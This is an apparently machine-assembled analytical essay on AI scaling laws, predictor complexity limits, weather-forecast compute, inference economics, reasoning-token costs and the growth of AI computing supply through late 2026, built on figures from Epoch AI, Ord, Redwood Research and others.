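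Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters of a small language model each one would adjust in training. Some groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. But the slope is uncertain by 0.2, so α could be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44, and halving the loss could take 5 times as many parameters or 30 million times as many. The theory also requires the data exponent to be lower than the parameter exponent, but it is higher in both Kaplan's law (0.095 against 0.076) and the corrected Chinchilla formula (0.366 against 0.348). Most tokens become easier to predict gradually, so Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

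The superposition theory comes closer, although 0.91 is more than two standard errors from 1. A review of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that matching exponents aren't enough to identify the mechanism behind the loss. A better test would be whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the model's width or the feature statistics.

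Cagnetta and colleagues ran the most demanding test, because they predicted two different exponents for two kinds of text. Their theory also explained how the loss at each context length falls with more data. They estimated γ from trained models, since counting every long word sequence directly is infeasible, but models of quite different designs gave the same value. The main weakness is that the usable contexts in these experiments were a few dozen tokens long, while current models accept 100,000 or more.

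### Does the text set the exponent, or the network?

The data exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues conflict with *Neural Scaling Universality*, which puts the exponent for data at one-third for nearly any text. The one-third comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, the signal that adjusts the parameters fades, and learning slows according to a power law. The paper combines this with the inverse law for width and a similar one for depth, the number of layers. Layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out as the network gets deeper. Doubling both width and depth takes 8 times the parameters, and halving the part of the loss due to limited training takes 8 times the data. Multiplying the two gives the paper's 64-fold figure for compute.

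The evidence for an exponent of one-third is fairly good. In four models from the Pythia family, the exponent for training time came out between 0.31 and 0.37 when the researchers fitted it to the data instead of fixing it in advance. Pythia provides weaker evidence for the laws for width and depth, because that fit estimates three constants from only six models. To explain the conflict, the paper suggests that the exponent depends on the text early in training, when a model spreads its probability over many words, and later settles at one-third.

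Other experiments from 2026 complicate both positions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports scaling laws in models trained on random walks through networks of points, where the data contain no power law, so a power law in the data isn't necessary. But the exponents shifted steadily when the training text came from simpler and simpler language generators, which a theory of fixed exponents does not easily explain. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the loss of a model that predicts each word only from the one before, based on the model's width, the size of the vocabulary and the frequencies of words. The derived curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. Since several different mechanisms can produce a power law, finding one is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

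### Limits on any predictor

All these theories are about neural networks, and a different kind of algorithm might avoid the steep rise in computation. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It averages the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if it eventually converges to correct predictions on all computable patterns, as Solomonoff's does. According to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Solomonoff proved that the expected distance between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all predictions, is finite, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

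No computer can run this predictor, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol and no general method can identify them. A version with a time limit can run, but it is so general that it needs a huge search. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes one for sequences of zeros and ones. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It then predicts with the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. That takes about 2^(2n+2) steps, so each further symbol quadruples the work. After 40 symbols, a single prediction takes about 5 × 10^24 steps, eight times the number of operations used to train Chinchilla.

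Legg's main theorem sets a minimum length for the predictor's program. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, apart from a constant.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself be at least about that complex, even with unlimited time, memory and data. For any predictor, we can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program for this sequence is just the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn everything up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n, which means the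 predictor's complexity is at least about n.

This rules out a short program that learns everything, but it doesn't explain a steep computing cost. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, so the required length grows roughly in step with n. (The length is that of the learning program. What the program picks up from the data doesn't count.)

The theorem barely constrains running time. Legg's search program is short, yet it learns every sequence whose n-th symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, so only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. The proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time. By such a measure, a predictor of all sequences up to a given complexity must be about as complex itself. That minimum is modest, while the search takes an astronomical amount of computing time,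 and the computation needed to predict real text or weather could be anywhere in between. To narrow the range, Legg suggests restricting both the predictors and the sequences, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, though this makes the analysis much harder.

Legg also showed that beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no fixed system of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That would apply to machine designers as well as human ones.

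### Weather and chaos

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives 8 times as many cells. The time step must also halve, because otherwise air or waves could cross a whole cell in one step and make the calculation unstable. The model therefore needs 16 times the compute. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced its grid spacing from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016. If the vertical layers and time steps had kept pace, this refinement alone would have multiplied the work by about 300,000.

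Chaos limits how much a more accurate starting state extends a forecast, because small errors in that state grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the errors double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when they reach 16 times their original size. It is then useful for eight days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and halving it again adds two more. If each halving took 16 times the compute, four extra days would take 256 times the compute.

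*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the computing capacity of NOAA, the US weather agency, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. Capacity grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, each tenfold increase in computing was associated with an error about a third of a degree lower. At an error of 3 °F, that is an 11% improvement. Under Kaplan's law, a tenfold increase in computing also lowers the total loss of language models by 11%, although they work in a completely different way.

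In the regressions, five-day forecasts were about 0.94 °F worse than three-day forecasts made with the same computing. At a third of a degree of improvement per tenfold increase, making five-day forecasts as accurate as three-day ones takes about 700 times the computing.

These figures probably overstate computing's contribution. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades, and a correlation between computing power and accuracy can't separate their effects from those of computing. Thompson, Ge and Manso reply that NOAA runs experiments before it gets new computers, to see whether longer calculations improve the forecasts. Those experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but not that it accounts for as much of the variation in accuracy as the regressions suggest, which is 73 to 94%.

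The study also found steady gains from exponentially more computing in other fields. In predicting the shapes of proteins, a tenfold increase in computing went with 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale, though only five systems had usable data. In chess, the same increase went with 242 more points on the Elo scale of playing strength, about half the difference between a master and a grandmaster.

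### Is the task expensive, or the method?

Learned weather models show how much the computation needed for a forecast can depend on the method. These neural networks, trained on decades of past weather, predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead in one step instead of the many small steps a physics model takes. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one, called AIFS, in regular service. It matched or beat the Centre's physics-based model on many measures and used roughly a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

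So most of the computing used to run a forecast was due to the method. The comparison leaves out the computing used to train AIFS and to prepare its data. Physics-based models helped to produce the reconstructions of past weather it was trained on, and they help to produce the estimate of the current atmosphere that it starts from. Chaos also affects a learned forecast, since errors in the starting state still grow. The fact that a forecast takes less computing is not evidence that the next improvement in accuracy will take a smaller multiple of compute.

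Chess has a similar history. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions per second. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite a study that found a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

For language models, it is unclear whether a better method would only reduce the computation needed by a fixed factor or also improve the exponent. In the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, two common network designs had the same exponent, which suggests that the exponent depends on the text. But they expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents, and they don't rule out undiscovered designs with better ones. Ramani and Jain's results with different optimizers also suggest that the method affects the exponent, though only in a simplified problem.

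Suppose a new method cut the compute that language models need by a factor of 1,000 but left the exponent at 0.178, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. With the same budget, developers could then lower the reducible loss by about 70%, which is less than two halvings, and the next halving would still take 49 times as much compute. With a method that reached the statistical minimum, each halving would take 4 times as much.

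## What does it cost to run an accurate predictor once it is trained?

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. Moving data from memory is often a larger expense than these operations, because a chip generating text is idle much of the time until the data arrives.

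### What a large model demands of its hardware

A chip has to fetch a parameter from memory before it can multiply anything by it. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each fill 2 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold, so operators spread large models over many chips. The chips read through the parameters to write one token, then read through them again to write the next, because each token depends on the one before it. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory, therefore usually limits how fast a model writes.

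A model processes a prompt faster than it writes a reply because the chips have all the prompt's tokens from the start. They can process thousands of tokens for each parameter they fetch, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Batching brings a similar benefit to writing, because a server that answers hundreds of users at once can use each parameter it fetches for all of them.

Users can't share their contexts, though. The model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each later token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation, and the chips must read a user's whole cache to generate each new token for that user.

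Agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, mostly reread stored context. It supplied more than 85% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stored tokens cost much less than new ones, but they take up memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024.

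A chip's peak number of operations per second has become a poor guide to how many AI agents it can serve. Epoch AI built an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that index, Nvidia's GB300 can do 8 times the agent work of the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports these figures and adds that the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a check with a real model.

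### A trillion parameters on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and can read 576 terabytes per second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

1. **Memory.** At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes 280 megabytes, so 870 users need another 244 gigabytes. All of this fits easily.
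2. **Reading.** One pass through the parameters takes 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second, or 0.87 milliseconds. For 1,000 output tokens that makes 0.87 seconds, however many users share the pass. Reading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user.
3. **Arithmetic.** This takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, two-thirds of it for the prompt.
4. **Overlap.** The rack can do arithmetic for some requests while it reads memory for others, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace.

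With 100 users, reading takes 0.92 seconds and arithmetic only 0.15, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, both take 1.3 seconds and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens per second, which cuts the cost per token by a factor of six. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Its final estimate is 400,000 tokens per second for the rack. This assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass.

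In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the rent for AI computing at 10 to 13 billion dollars a year per gigawatt. If we assume the rack and its cooling draw 150 kilowatts, it rents for about 170 to 220 dollars an hour. It generates 1.44 billion tokens in that hour, so a million output tokens cost 12 to 15 cents, including the work of reading 8 million input tokens.

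That is close to a minimum, since it assumes a rack that is always full and leaves out staff, research, training and profit. Context length matters even more. By Epoch AI's estimates, the same kind of hardware generates one-fortieth as many tokens per second when each request has 128,000 input tokens instead of 8,000. The cost rises to about 5 or 6 dollars per million output tokens, unless the server can reuse a context it has already processed.

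### Why a better model need not cost more to run

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so a larger model needs proportionally more computation to run. Sparse models send each token through only a few of their experts, so the computation they need depends less on their total size. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are both sparse. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while the smaller one has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model therefore has 5.6 times the parameters but needs only 1.4 times the operations per token, and it scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison.

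The larger model still needs 5.6 times the memory. When many people use a model at once, sparsity also reduces memory reads less than it reduces arithmetic, because their tokens go to different experts and the chips have to fetch nearly all of them. The Kimi calculation therefore includes all 500 gigabytes.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Dense models were the cheapest way to get low scores, but their scores leveled off at about 60% correct. Sparse models were cheaper for higher scores. They were also newer on average, so sparsity may not fully explain their advantage.

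A simpler way to save memory and time is to store the parameters at lower precision. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts both the memory and the reading time to a quarter. Coarser rounding eventually makes the predictions worse, so developers can't reduce the precision many times.

A developer can also use more compute in training to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would match its loss if it trained on about 2.6 times as much text. Training would take 1.3 times the compute, and running the model would take half as much per token. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need 21 times the text and about 5 times the training compute. A model an eighth of the size could never match Chinchilla, because its limited size alone would add more loss than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. In Ruiloba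 Portilla's data, developers' models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute.

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a large one. The large model can supply worked solutions that the small one would rarely find by itself. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Below some size, a model probably can't be a good general agent, no matter which model it learns from.

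### Spending more on each answer

Since late 2024 developers have also sold reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each token of that reasoning costs money, but the reasoning lets the model split up a problem, detect a mistake and try another approach. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens often adds roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy, until accuracy levels off.

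The most careful measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a context filled up, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could also keep submitting new answers. The table puts two of their results beside two earlier ones, with the increase in tokens that would add 10 points if the curve were straight:

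| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Tokens for 10 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 100 times | about 60 | 2.2 times |
| MATH, hardest level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | up to 30 times | 28 | 3.4 times |
| FrontierMath, average of six models (2025–26) | 10 times | 11.7 | 7 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam, the same six models | 78 times | 11.9 | 39 times |

FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. In other areas, longer runs hardly helped. Nearly doubling the token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raised the score by 0.3 points, as did a 625-fold increase on HealthBench, a medical test. The usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro was already 16 million tokens, so most of the benefit may have come below that level.

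These gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, and the gain varied so much between models that the 11.7-point figure has a margin of error of 11 points. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that help and 8.3 without it. A user without an answer key would gain less, because someone would have to identify the correct submission.

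More reasoning can also replace some training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla reports that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 25 times the inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but those two token counts differ by a factor of 14. This substitution has a limit, because scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of the data.

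### Does recent progress rest on spending that can't last?

If AI progress came mainly from longer reasoning, each gain would multiply the cost of every answer, and AI would soon cost more than the people it was meant to replace. Toby Ord thinks this has partly happened.

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the ordinary model it was probably built on. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on the hardest MATH problems. It would have scored only 6 points higher using the same number of tokens as the ordinary model, so the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME.

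Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales badly. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and the chart has few points. In one published comparison, at a much smaller scale, performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training method as with an older one.

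Two months later Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, turned to the price of finished work. The research group METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of an attempt by the length of the task to get an hourly rate. On the tasks where they were cheapest, agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 40 dollars (OpenAI's o3), against 120 dollars for a human engineer. On longer tasks the rates climbed:

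- Grok 4 reached 13 dollars an hour where its performance began to level off.
- GPT-5 cost 13 dollars an hour on 45-minute tasks and 120 on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost 350 dollars an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its longest.

For GPT-5, this means an attempt at the two-hour task cost about 240 dollars, 25 times as much as an attempt at the 45-minute task. The cost rose nearly tenfold with each doubling of task length.

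Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a higher bill isn't by itself a sign of trouble, since people also charge more for longer jobs. Suppose an agent used to do a one-hour task for 12 dollars and now does a four-hour task for 48. Its price has quadrupled but is still a tenth of what a human engineer would charge. Progress of that kind can continue indefinitely. If the four-hour task cost 240 dollars instead, the agent's price would be half the engineer's, and one more doubling would make them equal. Redwood Research wants to reserve the term "inference scaling" for this second case.

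Redwood Research thinks the cost of running an agent at first grows roughly in proportion to task length, and that returns get worse near the limit of the agent's ability. For tasks with easily checked results, it suggests that doubling the length near that limit might take 8 times the compute, which is close to the GPT-5 figure. Better models raise the limit. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from raising the limit, except for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference relative to human cost.

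But this is only a suspicion, because the charts in the post use made-up data and the 8-fold figure is a rough guess. Ord has real data on hourly rates, which are the right measure given Redwood Research's distinction. In Ord's chart, the rate rises with the time horizon, even at each agent's cheapest point. However, the correlation is weak, the sample is small, and Ord suspects that the costs for OpenAI's models are several times too high. Ord also didn't plot the rates against release dates, so the chart can't show a trend over time.

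Other evidence supports Redwood Research's view of the progress from one reasoning model to the next. McFadyen and colleagues held the token budget fixed and found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison. On four of the six, newer models also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores would have risen if the price of running the test had stayed constant. Among the models that offered the best value, progress would have been 48% slower on GPQA Diamond, but only about 15% slower on mock AIME and 19% slower on SWE-bench Verified, a software test with very few data points. So Ord seems right about the first jump to reasoning models and about a large part of the gains on science questions. Most of the improvement in mathematics and software since then apparently didn't depend on spending more per answer.

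### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on mock AIME. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens, which matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. According to Epoch AI, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The later model charged more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

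A more recent estimate is far higher. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the price of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, falls 73-fold a year, taking the median across score levels. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, but this drops to 27-fold without one level, where the very expensive o1 sets the starting price. The first model to reach a score is often unusually expensive, so a trend that starts there looks very steep. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly decline for the highest scores and only a 1.7-fold decline for the lowest. These figures support little more than the claim that prices fall at least several-fold a year.

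Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. This can happen even as the cost of a given quality of answer falls. If one of today's best answers costs 100 dollars, an equally good answer might cost 10 to 20 dollars in a year, while the best answer then might cost 300 dollars or more.

Prices from September 2026 show the same split. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 66 and cost $3.69 per task. Its predecessor, Fable 5, cost $3.14. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 for roughly a third of the price.

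Bills haven't fallen along with prices, because token use grew more than 25-fold in a year, according to the same report. A task for an agent can take dozens of times as many tokens as a chat message. In The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026), an analyst told the news agency AFP that some companies were paying more for an employee's tokens than for the employee. Others have moved their simpler work to small models.

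## Is the supply of computing power keeping up?

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 90-fold in under three years, which is the increase the original Chinchilla formula requires to halve the reducible loss. But better chips account for only about a quarter of the doublings in compute, and bigger budgets for nearly all the rest.

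### The factors behind a training run

The compute of a training run depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak the run achieves, and the running time. Money and electricity come in indirectly. A budget buys a certain number of operations per dollar, and a power supply supports a certain number per joule, so both limit how many chips of a given speed a developer can use. Most of the current growth rates are in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the same month:

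| Quantity | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | 1.6 times since 2015 | Peak speeds of machine-learning chips |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49 times since 2023 | Peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter, divided by what buyers paid |
| Operations per joule | 1.4 times | Peak speed per watt of the leading chips |
| New capacity sold per quarter | 2.5 times since 2024 | Chip sales, weighted by speed |
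| Cost of leading training runs | 3.5 times | Estimates for individual models |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times since 2020 | Estimates for the top five models |

If the chips in the sales data get faster at the usual rate of 1.6-fold a year, the number sold must also be growing about 1.6-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.6). Training compute grows fivefold a year. Dividing that by the 1.6-fold gain in chip speed leaves about 3.1-fold a year for more chips, longer training runs and better use of the chips combined. Epoch AI lists longer runs as a source of growth but gives no separate rate for them on the dashboard. The table's figures are also roughly consistent. If compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute every year, close to the 1.49 measured from chip sales.

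Running time can't keep growing for long. Suppose a developer must finish a model by a fixed date, buys the chips once, and can't change the chips or the method during the run. Starting later means better chips and methods but less time to use them. If each year chips improve by 49% and algorithmic efficiency triples, as in Ord's example, each year of waiting makes the run progress about 4.5 times as fast. The best running time is then 1/ln 4.5 years, or eight months, and it is shorter if progress is faster.

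### How steady is the gain per dollar?

The 49% figure matters most for anyone with a fixed budget. To get it, Epoch AI took 24 kinds of AI chip, added up the peak speed of all the units sold in each quarter, and divided the total by spending in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval for this average is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since the early 2010s it has grown more slowly, at 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

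Peak speeds also overstate the hardware's performance, since real programs rarely reach them. Epoch AI prices the chips that Google and Amazon design at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

On the other hand, the measure leaves out the gain from using lower precision. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision scores the same, even though a developer who can train at that precision gets roughly twice the operations. But the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

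### From Moore's law to the spending boom

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. Epoch AI more recently estimated similar growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of it to higher spending.

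Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University warned in *AI and Compute* (2022) that such growth would soon become unaffordable. They started from an even steeper trend. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used to train record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. They expected costs, chip supply and engineering problems to end that trend.

They were right that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Five years later, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. That is a 1,600-fold increase, while doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 200,000-fold. Growth slowed but still averaged more than fourfold a year.

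The money came from a boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about 4 billion dollars in early 2023 to 60 billion at the end of 2025, with at least 48 billion of that going to Nvidia. Spending grew 16-fold and performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold.

### Late 2026

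Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which have the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings. Epoch AI also estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold because memory and the links between chips also improved.

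The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

Developers' spending has grown even faster than the industry's. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reports that OpenAI committed to about 50 billion dollars for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year to rent all of the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

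Even this isn't enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, though the chips themselves keep getting cheaper per operation.

### Why are Claude's training runs so small?

Fleets of this size have not always led to enormous training runs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and many of them much less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Grok 4, released a year earlier, therefore used at least five times as much as most of those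 Claude models.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

By a rough calculation, a run of this kind uses a small share of Anthropic's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the use of at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would complete 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Ten such runs would occupy the fleet for a month, and the fleet has grown a lot since. Each run takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour, that costs 140 million dollars, between 1 and 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. Anthropic put the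 cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model from early 2025, at a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025).

Training released models therefore takes up a small share of the computing, unless the exceptions are huge. Even a model that used 10^27 FLOP would occupy the 2025 fleet for only a month. The rest of the computing must go to experiments, runs that never become products, and serving customers, but Kaplan's figure can't show how much goes to each.

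Developers have good reasons to keep the final training run small. A smaller model costs less to serve, and a smaller run leaves more chips for research experiments, which can find better methods that lower the cost of every later model. McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms. He adds that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

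Increasing a 10^26 FLOP run 90-fold would bring it to 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could complete in about six months. The hardware for one such increase therefore already exists, though a developer would have to give up all other uses of the site during that time. A second 90-fold increase would occupy the site for more than 40 years.

### How long does a 90-fold increase take?

Suppose a developer's training budget never changes and hardware price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year. The number of years, t, for a 90-fold increase follows from

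1.49^t = 90, so t = ln 90 / ln 1.49 ≈ 11.3 years

With the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the answer is anywhere from 9 to 15 years. At the slower pace that has held since the early 2010s, it is 16 years. If the budget also grows, the two growth rates multiply:

| Growth of the budget per year | Years for 90 times the compute | Budget at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | Unchanged |
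| 1.7 times, like recent investment by the big cloud companies | 4.8 | 13 times |
| 3.5 times, like the cost of leading training runs | 2.7 | 30 times |

At the fastest rate, a developer who starts with a budget of 500 million dollars needs about 15 billion for the first 90-fold increase in computing power and more than 450 billion for the second. Each increase halves the reducible loss. Raising spending brings the first halving more than eight years sooner, but spending can keep rising only while someone can afford it.

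### What limits the supply?

**Electric power.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers' power needs had doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, Colossus 1, drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. If the trend continues, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost 200 billion dollars. The trend has held so far, with the largest sites approaching one gigawatt in late 2026.

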